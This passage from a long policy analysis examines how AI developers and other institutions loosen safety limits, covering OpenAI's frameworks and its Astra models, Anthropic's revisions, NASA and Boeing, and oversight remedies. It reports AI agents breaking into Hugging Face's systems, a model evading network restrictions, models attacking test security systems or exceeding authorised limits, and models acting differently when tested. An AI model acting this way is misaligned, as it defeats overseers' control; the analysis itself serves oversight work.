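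One defense of OpenAI's reading is that if the danger comes from models that can act alone for long periods, safeguards against it add little to a model that cannot. However, the framework already allowed for this argument in an appendix, which lists several ways to show that a model's safeguards against misalignment are good enough. One of them is to show that the model lacks the autonomy to cause severe harm. On the critics' reading, OpenAI still had to meet the requirement, perhaps with that evidence, while on OpenAI's reading the requirement did not apply.

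The practical difference may have been small, because OpenAI did test for autonomy and its Safety Advisory Group agreed with the conclusion. But the readings differ on what happens when the evidence is uncertain. OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on stand-in tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the best results in the world on tests of completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI applied the stricter rules when it was unsure about the model's hacking ability but not when it was unsure about autonomy, although its tests suggested that the model was below the autonomy threshold.

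The plain text supports the critics' reading. Nathan Calvin, who also criticised Anthropic's rewrite, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This objection is harder to answer, because OpenAI published its reading in the document that accompanied the model, when outsiders could no longer influence the decision. The framework's text had not changed, so comparing versions would not have revealed OpenAI's reading.

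The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public finding appears to have followed. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had the required safeguards against misalignment.

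### A separate framework for regulators

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It is the framework that SB 53 requires, and the public summary of the one that the EU's code of practice requires. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework plays a similar role.

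The legal document is broader in some ways. It covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far less than the harms in the Preparedness Framework. It also brings back persuasion under the name "harmful manipulation", presumably because of the EU code, although OpenAI has not yet defined any levels for it. For cybersecurity it has three tiers, and the highest is worded almost the same as the Critical threshold.

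Several of OpenAI's more specific promises appear only in the voluntary document:

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| No release while the remaining risk is too high | Yes | Yes |
| Halt development at the highest level until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Yes | No |
| Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model at High in cybersecurity | Yes, although OpenAI reads this narrowly | No specific promise |
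| Conditions for lowering safeguards after a rival's release | Yes | No |
| Publishing a changelog with reasons within 30 days | No promise | Yes, for material updates |

If OpenAI kept training a model that could break into critical systems unaided, and had not decided what safeguards the model needed, it would violate the Preparedness Framework. It is hard to find a commitment in the legal document that this would violate. OpenAI writes there that it may approve further development when the remaining risk is acceptable. It commits to withholding release when the risk is too high, but not to stopping development. The legal document also mainly covers released models, and covers internal ones only in some cases.

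The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on the Preparedness Framework being the document that SB 53 made binding. Under the new arrangement, OpenAI could answer a similar complaint by saying that the disputed sentence is not in its legal framework. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might still apply to a promise in the voluntary document, but the state would have to prove that OpenAI had misled people, which is harder than proving that it had broken a promise.

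Section 7 of the legal document describes how OpenAI can change the document. The Safety Advisory Group, several heads of department and the company's top executives can propose updates, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the EU. It then publishes the changes with a justification within 30 days of the update. OpenAI must review the document at least once a year.

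The boards receive updates "for oversight", but section 7 does not require their approval. Even so, this procedure is better than the one for the Preparedness Framework, where the chief executive or a delegate has the final say and OpenAI has not promised to publish a list of changes. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can make decisions without it. OpenAI therefore has stronger rules for changing the document that limits development less.

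The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face breach fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules in California's SB 53. OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach voluntarily and has since asked California for a tougher law.

### Astra, from first warning to release

OpenAI went from a first warning about Astra to its release in less than four weeks:

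- **7 August 2026:** OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It paused activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.
- **18 August:** It disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks, that its largest planned training run was still on hold, and that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.
- **28 August:** It restarted the large run.
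- **1 September:** It confirmed that Astra was Critical, and judged that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release.
- **3 September:** It began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face breach and was meant to make the company's training systems more secure. The pause applied only to OpenAI's latest models intended for release, and to their reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. It was not the halt that version 2 requires. OpenAI has not given exact dates, so the pause may have begun, or even ended, before the company issued its warning about Astra.

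The work that continued after 7 August matters more for the halt clause. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs* lists the controls that OpenAI announced that day, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger encryption of the model's weights, and monitoring of Astra's reasoning, with the ability to interrupt risky activity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements by 18 August, while a significant number of other workloads were still paused. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said those would stay paused for as long as it took to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

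The new monitoring used a lot of computing power, about 20% as much as the activity it monitored. If it detected a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff had to pause the activity unless they established within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

The case that OpenAI complied starts from the wording of the clause, which requires a halt only "until we have specified" adequate safeguards. OpenAI had already begun tightening security while developing Astra. When it saw that the model might be Critical, it applied its strictest requirements and stopped whatever did not meet them. It formally classified Astra as Critical only on 1 September, after it had tested the safeguards and judged them sufficient. On this reading, OpenAI never developed a model it had classified as Critical without knowing what protections the model needed.

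It can also be argued that the clause took effect on 7 August. OpenAI has usually treated a model as being above a threshold when it cannot rule this out. It did so with GPT-5.3-Codex, and it describes the practice in the Frontier Governance Framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company was taking the same approach with Astra as it had with biology in 2025. If being unable to rule out a crossing counts as a crossing, OpenAI should have halted all further development of Astra on 7 August unless it already had a Critical standard.

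OpenAI does not seem to have had a complete safety and security standard for Astra. It writes that it held back the larger training runs for future versions of Astra while it "established higher bars" for their safety and security, which suggests it was still working on the standard in mid-August. On 18 August it also said it needed a broader approach that went beyond the current framework. Some Astra training continued in the meantime. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it classified Astra as Critical without having published an update.

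Version 2 does not settle three points on which the two readings differ:

| | Reading on which OpenAI complied | Reading on which it did not |
|---|---|---|
| When the clause takes effect | When OpenAI classifies the model as Critical | When OpenAI cannot rule it out |
| What "specified" means | OpenAI has set requirements internally | OpenAI has completed a standard, probably in the framework |
| What it has to halt | Work that does not meet the requirements | All further development of the model |

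OpenAI can make a good argument based on the literal wording of the clause, mainly because it never promised to publish the safeguards it specified. But if an internal document is enough, the promise is very weak, since a company could write one quickly and continue development. A reader of version 2 in 2025 would probably have expected OpenAI to publish a Critical standard first and then measure the model against it. Instead, OpenAI did something closer to writing the standard and securing the model at the same time.

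The original framework set a stricter condition for ending a halt. In 2023, OpenAI gave the example of forecasting a Critical level in cybersecurity six months before a new model finished training. It would stop training the model until it had safeguards in place to keep the risk at High or below, and an outside audit would have to confirm this before the model could reach Critical. Under Version 2, OpenAI can end a halt once it has specified the safeguards, even if they are not yet in place. It must still have sufficient safeguards during development, but it decides for itself whether they are sufficient.

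OpenAI's published evidence for Astra's safeguards is encouraging but hard to interpret. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very difficult hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The released model has further layers of protection, and at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

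Under version 2, OpenAI is supposed to set a minimum effectiveness for each safeguard. It did not give these minimums in its September announcement, so readers could not tell whether 91.5% was comfortably above the requirement or whether OpenAI had decided afterwards that 91.5% was enough. OpenAI claimed that Astra's safeguards met the normal standard and did not invoke the clause about rivals.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

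On 28 September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's internal standards can hold under commercial pressure. The company had a planned launch date and a finished successor to its flagship model, which is when it would be most likely to interpret the rules in its own favour. It had praised the original Astra in September for staying within its authorised scope, so it could presumably have presented the new model as a small update to a product it had already judged safe.

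On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got round its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

OpenAI seems to have based both decisions more on its own judgment than on a published threshold. Outsiders do not know how reliably a model must stay within its limits before OpenAI will release it. If OpenAI later releases GPT-6.1 Astra, or a renamed version of it, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the model improved or the requirement changed.

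### Waiting for a new framework

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In its own post that day, OpenAI promised only to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment and better reflect what future models can do. The company said it would involve outside organisations but gave no date.

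OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December 2026. It was still using the old levels in November, when it rated its new hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and gave a few approved customers access. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI had used the model to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the widely used Linux operating system. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown.

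The latest published text still contains the halt clause, but the clause may now do little to restrict OpenAI on cybersecurity. It applies only until OpenAI has specified safeguards for Critical models, and OpenAI's release of two such models implies that it believes it has done so. After that, OpenAI only has to judge that each new model's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The clause could still matter for biology and AI self-improvement if OpenAI has not yet specified Critical safeguards in those areas.

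By the time OpenAI publishes a Critical standard for cybersecurity, it will already know how Astra and GPT-6 Cyber performed. Even a sound standard could describe little more than the safeguards those models happen to have. If OpenAI puts the standard only in the Preparedness Framework, it will not be subject to the company's 30-day commitment to publish and justify changes, which covers only the legal document.

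## What the cases share and where they differ

A NASA official waived the fail-safe rule a week before a shuttle launch, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. New York, by contrast, finished rewriting the RAISE Act nine months before the new version was due to take effect. The table gives one change from each of the seven cases, chosen for its clear dates if the case had several.

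| Case | Limit | Who could change it | Route | Time to next launch | Reason given | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle | Critical parts need a backup | NASA managers | Waiver | One week | Backup ring would usually work (stated after the accident) | None until the inquiry |
| Boeing 737 MAX | MCAS assessed at 0.6 degrees of movement | Boeing, which had to document changes for the FAA | FAA assessed an outdated version | Changed in 2016, carrying passengers by 2018 | Flight-test results | None until after the crashes |
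| EU AI Act | Stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | No amendment yet, but counting rules affect its reach | No change yet | Governments seeking one cite the burden on companies | Act and guidelines |
| New York's RAISE Act | No deployment of unreasonably risky models | Legislature and governor | Amendment after renegotiation | No particular model | Vague duties, and a wish to match California | Both texts; leaks about the talks |
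| Chip exports | Licences normally refused at a performance of 4,800 or more | President and Commerce Department | Amendment | About six months to reported shipments | Controls should keep up with technology | Rule at once, licence figures ten months later |
| Anthropic | Security against most insiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with board approval | Amendment | Eight days | Insiders add little to the relevant risks | Changelog and redline |
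| OpenAI | Misalignment safeguards for skilled hacking models | OpenAI's leadership | New reading | Same day | Ambiguous wording, and a model with too little autonomy | System card; framework unchanged |

The shortest gaps are at NASA, Anthropic and OpenAI, which set their own limits and decided when to launch. Some of this could be coincidence. If a company released a model every 60 days and revised its policy on random dates, about one revision in eight would fall in the eight days before a release. Striking examples are also overrepresented in the table, since Anthropic made other changes at less awkward times. Nobody in the table gave a launch date as the reason for a change, even when a launch was days away.

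A government can also gain financially from loosening a limit. The US government takes a 25% cut of the H200 chip sales it allows, so the chip case is only partly like the two legislative cases.

### A promise that gets more expensive

A limit is easy to announce when the system it covers is years away, but keeping it may mean months of delay once the system is nearly finished. The economists Kydland and Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why even a well-meaning and far-sighted policymaker will be tempted to break such a promise, a problem now known as time inconsistency.

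One of their examples is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. The government can announce in advance that it will not build this protection, but people who understand that it will protect existing houses build there anyway, and the government then builds the levees. It makes the best available decision at each point and still ends up with a worse result than if it had been able to bind itself to its announcement.

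The general version has two periods. Let S be social welfare, x₁ and x₂ what people do in each period, and p₂ the policy in the second. A policymaker who chooses p₂ in the second period treats x₁ as fixed, because it has already happened. A policymaker who could commit at the start would also count this term:

(∂x₁/∂p₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The late decision matches the best plan only if people's early behaviour doesn't depend on the policy they expect later, or if that behaviour makes no overall difference to society, counting both its direct effects and its effects through what people do next.

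Kydland and Prescott wrote about economic policy, but the analogy to AI limits fits quite well. Here x₁ is how early a developer starts building safeguards, and p₂ is whether the limit holds at launch. Suppose building the safeguards early costs $20 million, while building them at the last minute would delay the launch at a cost of $100 million. A developer that is sure the limit will hold builds them early. If it thinks the chance that the limit will hold is below 20%, waiting is cheaper on average. It then reaches the launch date without safeguards, when loosening the limit would save it $100 million.

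Much of a limit's effect comes before anyone reaches it, because people act on what they expect to happen. Anthropic hoped that its policy would be an "internal forcing function" that made staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching. It reports that this worked for ASL-3, where the need to comply led it to build better filters against misuse. The effect depends on staff believing that the company would delay a launch if the safeguards weren't ready.

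The case most like the flood plain is Congress's 2022 decision to lift its deadline for modern crew-alerting systems. Boeing had two unfinished versions of the 737 MAX that lacked such a system, and by then refusing to certify them would have been costly. Even if Boeing did not plan on a reprieve, the next manufacturer in its position has a reason to expect one.

New York's rewrite of the RAISE Act fits this pattern less well. Legislators weakened the act before developers had spent much on complying, and no finished model's release depended on the change.

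Kydland and Prescott conclude that policymakers should follow rules instead of deciding case by case. They show that discretion does harm even when the policymaker understands the economy perfectly. People who set AI limits understand far less about what they are regulating, so discretion also helps them by letting them use what they learn. A rule strict enough to prevent this harm completely would also prevent them from correcting their early mistakes.

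### Drift without a decision

Time inconsistency explains why someone decides to loosen a limit near the end, but it doesn't fit the case of the shuttle's O-rings very well, because the standard for acceptable damage shifted over several years without anyone deciding to change it. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains this kind of change better.

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, pictured work as movement inside a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, which he compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Managers push workers away from economic failure, and workers themselves look for ways to save effort. These pressures are not random, so over time they move the work towards the limit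 of safe performance.

Staff notice cost and workload every day, but they may not notice the safety boundary until someone crosses it. Extra layers of protection can make this worse, because when several defences guard against the same accident, weakening one has no visible effect and nobody learns that it mattered. How far one person can safely weaken a defence also depends on what others have done to the remaining ones.

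Rasmussen's main example is a ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. The shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier, the lorries were overloaded, and the ship carried too many passengers. Separately, managers had moved the ship to a different port, which changed how it docked, and had put the crew under time pressure. Each decision made sense to the people who made it, but none of those people could see all the decisions together.

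NASA's defences weakened in a similar way. One official waived the rule requiring a backup, another repeatedly waived the launch constraint, and NASA cut back the reporting from which their superiors might have learned of the waivers. Vaughan's normalization of deviance describes how people came to accept the result, and Rasmussen's model adds the continuing pressures on them. MCAS fits too, because the engineers who strengthened it and the officials who assessed it were working from different versions.

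AI developers face the same two pressures. Anthropic's longer interval between tests was a reasonable response to workload, but it also doubled the time a model could go without a test. Different teams typically handle misuse filters, monitoring and security for model weights, and each might relax its own part while assuming that the other protections will still work.

Rasmussen drew his evidence largely from accidents, including those at Bhopal and Chernobyl. Organisations that faced the same pressures and stayed safe would not appear in it, so it cannot establish how often drift ends in disaster. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation, which confirms that the drift follows from his assumptions but does not test whether they hold in a real company.

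He also warned against treating every departure from a rule as a sign of danger. Workers almost never follow instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by following every rule. As a remedy, he preferred to make the real boundary visible to the people working near it. That is harder in AI, where nobody can yet say exactly where the boundary is.

### How small steps add up

Suppose that a regulator raises a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP by 10%, and does so seven times. Each increase applies to the figure left by the one before:

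10^25 × 1.1^7 ≈ 1.95 × 10^25

After seven increases of 10%, the threshold has risen by about 95%, but someone who compared each version only with the previous one would see no large change. Duties can shrink in the same way. If a developer weakened a safeguard by 10% seven times, the safeguard would have 0.9^7, or about 48%, of its original strength. With both sets of changes, the limit would apply at nearly twice the compute and require less than half the protection.

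None of the seven cases involves seven equal steps, and capability thresholds have no numbers to multiply. But Anthropic has reworded its threshold for AI research several times, and NASA used the worst damage so far as the standard for the next flight. In a real case, some steps may also loosen the limit and others tighten it, so working out the total change requires comparing the latest text with the original.

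Some limits are loosened by changing only a word or two. In early 2025 Meta replaced the file containing its safety framework without changing the version number. According to Zhu, Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the description of the models covered, so a model now had to exceed the abilities of existing frontier models to be covered, rather than just equal them.

### Letting the developer decide what the words mean

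A limit is easier to loosen when the party it binds also decides whether it has been reached. Mulloy took NASA's "constraint" to require a discussion of the latest data. OpenAI decided that a rule about hacking ability applied only to models with long-range autonomy. Anthropic's 30-day deadline starts when Anthropic determines that a model poses significant additional risk.

Developers have also made precise wording vaguer. xAI once set a maximum dishonesty rate of one in two on a test called MASK. By June 2026 it had replaced this with general criteria for acceptable risk, and it published no account of the revision. Google DeepMind had promised that it "will" update its safety cases (arguments that a model is safe enough) by testing them and revising its threat models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that the next version said safety cases "may be updated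 if deemed necessary". In the same revision, the company replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer check whether a particular council met.

A developer can be honest in leaving a limit vague. Anthropic writes that its preset capability levels proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Because its tests were inconclusive, more exact wording would not have solved this and might have given a false impression of precision.

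Who interprets the wording matters more than how vague it is. The ban in New York's original bill relied on the word "unreasonable", which is about as vague as any wording in a company's framework, but a court would have had the final say. In the EU, a company can argue that its model should be exempt, but the Commission decides. Vague wording is most dangerous when the same organisation wrote the rule, interprets it and wants to launch, as at NASA or OpenAI.

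### Pointing to rivals

Competition appears in most of the cases. Boeing was trying to keep up with Airbus. Supporters of the H200 decision pointed to competition from Huawei, and Hochul wanted New York to match California. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause partly because it expected other developers to continue, and OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival released a comparable model with weaker ones.

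Some frameworks make a company's limits depend partly on what competitors' models can already do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that one of Meta's thresholds applied only if a model "would uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a Meta model would not cross it if a competitor's model could already do the same thing. Google DeepMind added a provision to the third version of its framework that lets it consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. In both cases, one company's release can loosen another company's limit without any change to the framework's text.

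The argument for such provisions has some merit. The same study cites an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, as saying that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage while others go ahead with less protection. But like the case for Anthropic's rewrite, this argument takes rivals' behaviour as given.

Legal minimums can have a similar effect. In 2026, Microsoft changed its commitment to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve. According to Zhu, Microsoft wrote in its changelog that it was "adjusting" the schedule to fit regulatory obligations, but didn't mention that the interval had become longer.

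Competition can also raise standards. Anthropic says it hoped for a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first. Standards can also drift without competition. NASA's did under budget and schedule pressure, although nobody was racing it to launch a shuttle.

### Were the early limits simply wrong?

A more charitable explanation for most of these changes is that people set limits before they knew enough and later corrected them. If so, we would expect some limits to become stricter, the stated reasons to refer to new evidence, and the timing of changes to be unrelated to launches. We would also expect developers to describe the changes that weakened their commitments as clearly as the ones that strengthened them.

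Zhu's data support this explanation more than the headline figure of 75% suggests, because that figure leaves out new commitments. Developers added or strengthened about 250 commitments and weakened, removed or moved 230. In Google DeepMind's latest revision, most changes to existing commitments strengthened them. But these totals give a minor new reporting goal the same weight as a promise to pause, so they cannot show whether a framework became safer overall.

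The evidence on visibility is mixed too. On Zhu's strict count, developers failed to identify weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones. On the lenient count, where naming the general area is enough, they failed to identify 33% of weakened commitments and 30% of strengthened ones, a difference that could easily be chance. So developers usually gave some hint that a commitment had changed, and the gap on the strict count comes from whether they made clear that it had become weaker.

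Zhu considers two explanations from sociology. Under Vaughan's structural secrecy, an account would have gaps because the people writing it know only part of what changed, but this doesn't explain why the gaps would more often involve weakened commitments. Decoupling, in which an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure that differs from what it does, would predict that bias. Zhu therefore thinks decoupling fits better, but doesn't claim that anyone intended the bias. This conclusion seems tentative at best, because the bias almost disappears on the lenient count.

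Of the individual changes, the European Commission's decision to raise its draft figure for general-purpose models to 10^23 is the one best explained as a correction. The Commission had found academic projects among its own examples, and it changed the figure before the duties applied. OpenAI's stricter definition of Critical hacking ability and Anthropic's decision that models able to copy themselves did not automatically need ASL-3 also fit this explanation.

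Anthropic's 2026 rewrite fits only partly. The company had learned that its thresholds were ambiguous, which is a reason to redraw them. But it dropped the commitment to pause mainly because it thought pausing unilaterally would have serious drawbacks and might not help. Those drawbacks would have been serious even with perfect thresholds. New York's rewrite was mostly a political bargain, although Hochul's objection to vague wording had some merit.

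The explanation fails for the engineering cases. NASA's tests had made the joint look worse by the time officials waived the backup rule. At Boeing, the software came to exceed the assumed 0.6 degrees without anyone concluding that the assumption had been wrong. The explanation is also weak for the January 2026 export rule, whose new ceiling of 21,000 is just above the level of the chips the government wanted to allow. It is less clear whether the explanation fits Anthropic's narrower security standard and OpenAI's reading of its cybersecurity rule. Both companies gave reasons that could be right, but both changes helped a model that was about to launch.

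### Who leaves the evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI each weakened, removed or moved about 73% of the earlier commitments that Zhu traced. Anthropic accounts for 103 of the 230 such changes Zhu found across all developers, against 30 for OpenAI, but Zhu traced two Anthropic revisions, with 142 earlier commitments between them, and one OpenAI revision, with 41. The totals therefore don't show that Anthropic loosens its limits more than anyone else. They are also limited for other developers, because a company that made few commitments has few to weaken, and five of the twelve had published only one version, so Zhu had nothing to compare.

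Much of the evidence against Anthropic also comes from the company itself. It admitted missing a deadline and published marked-up copies of several revisions, which let critics find a change in a footnote the day after a launch. Zhu left all of these marked-up revisions out of the main count but separately traced one of them, from Version 3.0 to 3.1. Of 61 commitments, four had become weaker and one was new, and the marked-up copy showed all five changes. xAI has published no account of any of its revisions, so outsiders have to compare the texts themselves. At any developer, outsiders can learn of waivers or private interpretations of a policy only if someone discloses them.

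The number of known changes therefore does not measure how much each developer has loosened its limits. Ranking developers by this number would penalize those that publish the most and give the others a reason not to disclose changes.

Anthropic's disclosure is also incomplete. The changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it uses to meet legal requirements, covers four versions. When Zhu collected the documents, the first three versions were no longer on the site that hosts them, so readers could not check the changes Anthropic listed.

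Records of the engineering cases are far more complete because people died, and investigators then obtained the memos and test results. Organisations also loosen limits without causing an accident, but hardly anyone publishes the internal papers from those cases. We can therefore use the shuttle and the 737 MAX to study how loosening limits leads to disaster, but not to estimate how often it does.

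## How oversight bodies can prevent or record loosening

An oversight body, whether a regulator, an auditor or a company's board, needs to see an organisation's internal records before an accident, while it can still act on them. It can also make limits harder to loosen, and send people to check that they are being kept.

No single control blocks all six ways to loosen limits, and blocking one makes companies more likely to use the others. For example, a company that needs outside consent to amend a threshold may reinterpret it instead.

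### Recording more than changes to the text

Dated versions and redlines make an amendment hard to hide. The redline for Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy showed all five changes that Zhu traced, while developers' summaries often left changes out. But a redline of a complete rewrite marks nearly every word, so readers learn little from it. After a rewrite, a developer could instead publish a table that lists each old commitment beside its replacement, or notes that there is none.

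A redline shows only changes to a rule's text, so it misses new interpretations and waivers. To catch these, a developer needs a register in which each entry gives the rule, the new interpretation or exception, the model that benefits, who approved it and when. If OpenAI had been required to file such an entry in advance, outsiders could have disputed its interpretation of the cybersecurity rule before it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

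Anthropic has part of such a register. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each Risk Report to describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed, even temporarily, from those in the previous report. But months can pass between reports, and Anthropic decides what is noteworthy. Its Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation" and has no duty to publish them. OpenAI's legal framework commits staff to documenting why they accept a model's remaining risk and what could undermine that reasoning. An auditor could use this record, but OpenAI does not commit to publishing it in full.

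People may also leave an interpretation out of a register because they don't realise they are interpreting a rule. Mulloy, for example, seems to have sincerely believed his reading of a launch constraint. A register would work better if every launch decision had to list each rule that applied and how the system met it. Mulloy would then have had to write down what he thought a constraint required.

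Compute logs help regulators detect changed measurements. The developer files its planned compute and counting rules before training, then logs the running total during the run. In the European example, 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 26.3 days. If they run at 46% instead, the log will show 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP after ten days, compared with the planned 3.4 × 10^24. At that pace the model will cross the 10^25 threshold on the 26th day, so the regulator has about two weeks' notice. The log would also show when the run began and whether a supposedly small update involved a lot of further training.

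In the EU, a provider that expects to stay below the threshold doesn't have to file its estimate or the results of its monitoring. If a developer rents its chips, a regulator can check the developer's log against the cloud company's records, but if the developer owns them, the regulator has to rely on the developer's own records or inspect the data centre.

Outside trackers can record changes to a company's published policies without its cooperation, but they can't detect a waiver that the company keeps private. ConductAtlas (2026) stores dated copies of companies' documents, each with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. In August 2026 it reported an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but only a web page's list of recommended articles had changed. The page it compared had eight sentences, while the framework is 20 pages long, so the tracker may not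 have been checking the framework itself. Human readers are less likely to make this mistake, but they work more slowly. METR, for instance, compares the common elements of developers' safety policies and updated its comparison in December 2025.

### Fixing the tests in advance

A developer that chooses its tests and pass marks before it has a model's results cannot fit them to those results. Medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial in advance for the same reason. An AI developer would also have to register how many people will take part in each test and how hard testers will try to bring out the model's abilities, because both affect the result.

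Anthropic gave up fixed tests in 2024. It argued that they can miss new risks or give a warning too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. OpenAI still sets levels in advance, as one kind of evidence among others.

Anthropic's objection is a good reason to let developers add tests, but a weaker reason to let them drop old ones. A developer could always report the results of its registered tests and add newer tests. The new tests could count against a model immediately, but could clear it only if someone independent of the developer agreed.

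There is little direct evidence on how well registering a minimum refusal rate would work in AI. But it would at least have let readers check whether Astra's 91.5% refusal rate was a pass.

Fixed tests do not help when they are poor, as Anthropic found with its quick biology tests. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it found this in earlier work with OpenAI.

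### Which version governs a model

Under a version-in-force rule, the policy that applied when a model's main training run began governs that model until its release. A looser version applies only to later runs, but a stricter one applies at once. This removes most of what a developer would gain by loosening its policy late. Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard in May 2025, but Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the old one. A developer that knows this in advance also has more reason to build safeguards early.

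Aviation has a similar rule. An airliner normally has to meet the standards in force when its manufacturer applied for certification, and the application expires after five years. But the rule also protects the manufacturer from stricter standards adopted in the meantime, so an AI rule should block only the loosening of limits.

A developer could try to evade the rule by loosening its policy, restarting from a nearly finished model and calling the remaining training a new run. A compute log would expose this tactic. The European approach of treating all later training by the same provider as part of the same model would prevent it.

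### Making it harder to loosen than to tighten

A company should be able to tighten a limit immediately, but loosening one should require a waiting period and the agreement of someone without a stake in the launch. Mast's chip export bill includes a similar waiting period, in the form of 30 days' notice to Congress, and would let the government tighten the controls immediately. Anthropic's policy requires the same board approval to tighten a limit as to loosen one.

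Some amendments loosen limits in some ways and tighten them in others, as Anthropic's new threshold for novel weapons did. The approving body can assess these by applying the old and new texts to a range of real and hypothetical models. If the company's duties for any of these models would be weaker under the new text, that part of the change needs approval, even if the company calls it a clarification.

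Legal minimums keep a company from weakening its policy below a certain level, whether through a properly approved amendment or by citing a rival's weaker safeguards. The EU has a general minimum, since the Commission can act against a provider that does not adequately reduce systemic risk. Neither California's law nor New York's final text sets a minimum for a developer's thresholds. Companies can also come to treat a minimum as a target. Microsoft cited regulatory obligations when it began discussing improvements to its framework half as often.

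Expiry dates stop a temporary waiver from becoming permanent by default, but they don't prevent repeated renewal. Before the Challenger accident, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed NASA's solid rocket booster project, waived a launch constraint for one flight at a time and renewed the waiver for each new flight. Renewal therefore has to get harder each time. A second renewal could require new evidence and a more senior official's approval, and after that the organisation would have to fix the problem or amend the limit openly.

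### Reviews and audits

METR's outside review of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows how a reviewer can avoid endorsing a text that later changes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR had, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic then planned changes to its report. METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews, explained the differences, and promised another update if the final text affected its opinions. Without such a promise, a company could get a favourable review of one text and then publish a different one.

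Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 7 July 2026. Under the act, an auditor will check whether a developer has followed its own framework and published a justification for any material change within 30 days. The auditor must also report material deviations and the reasons for them, which could reveal some waivers that a developer never announced.

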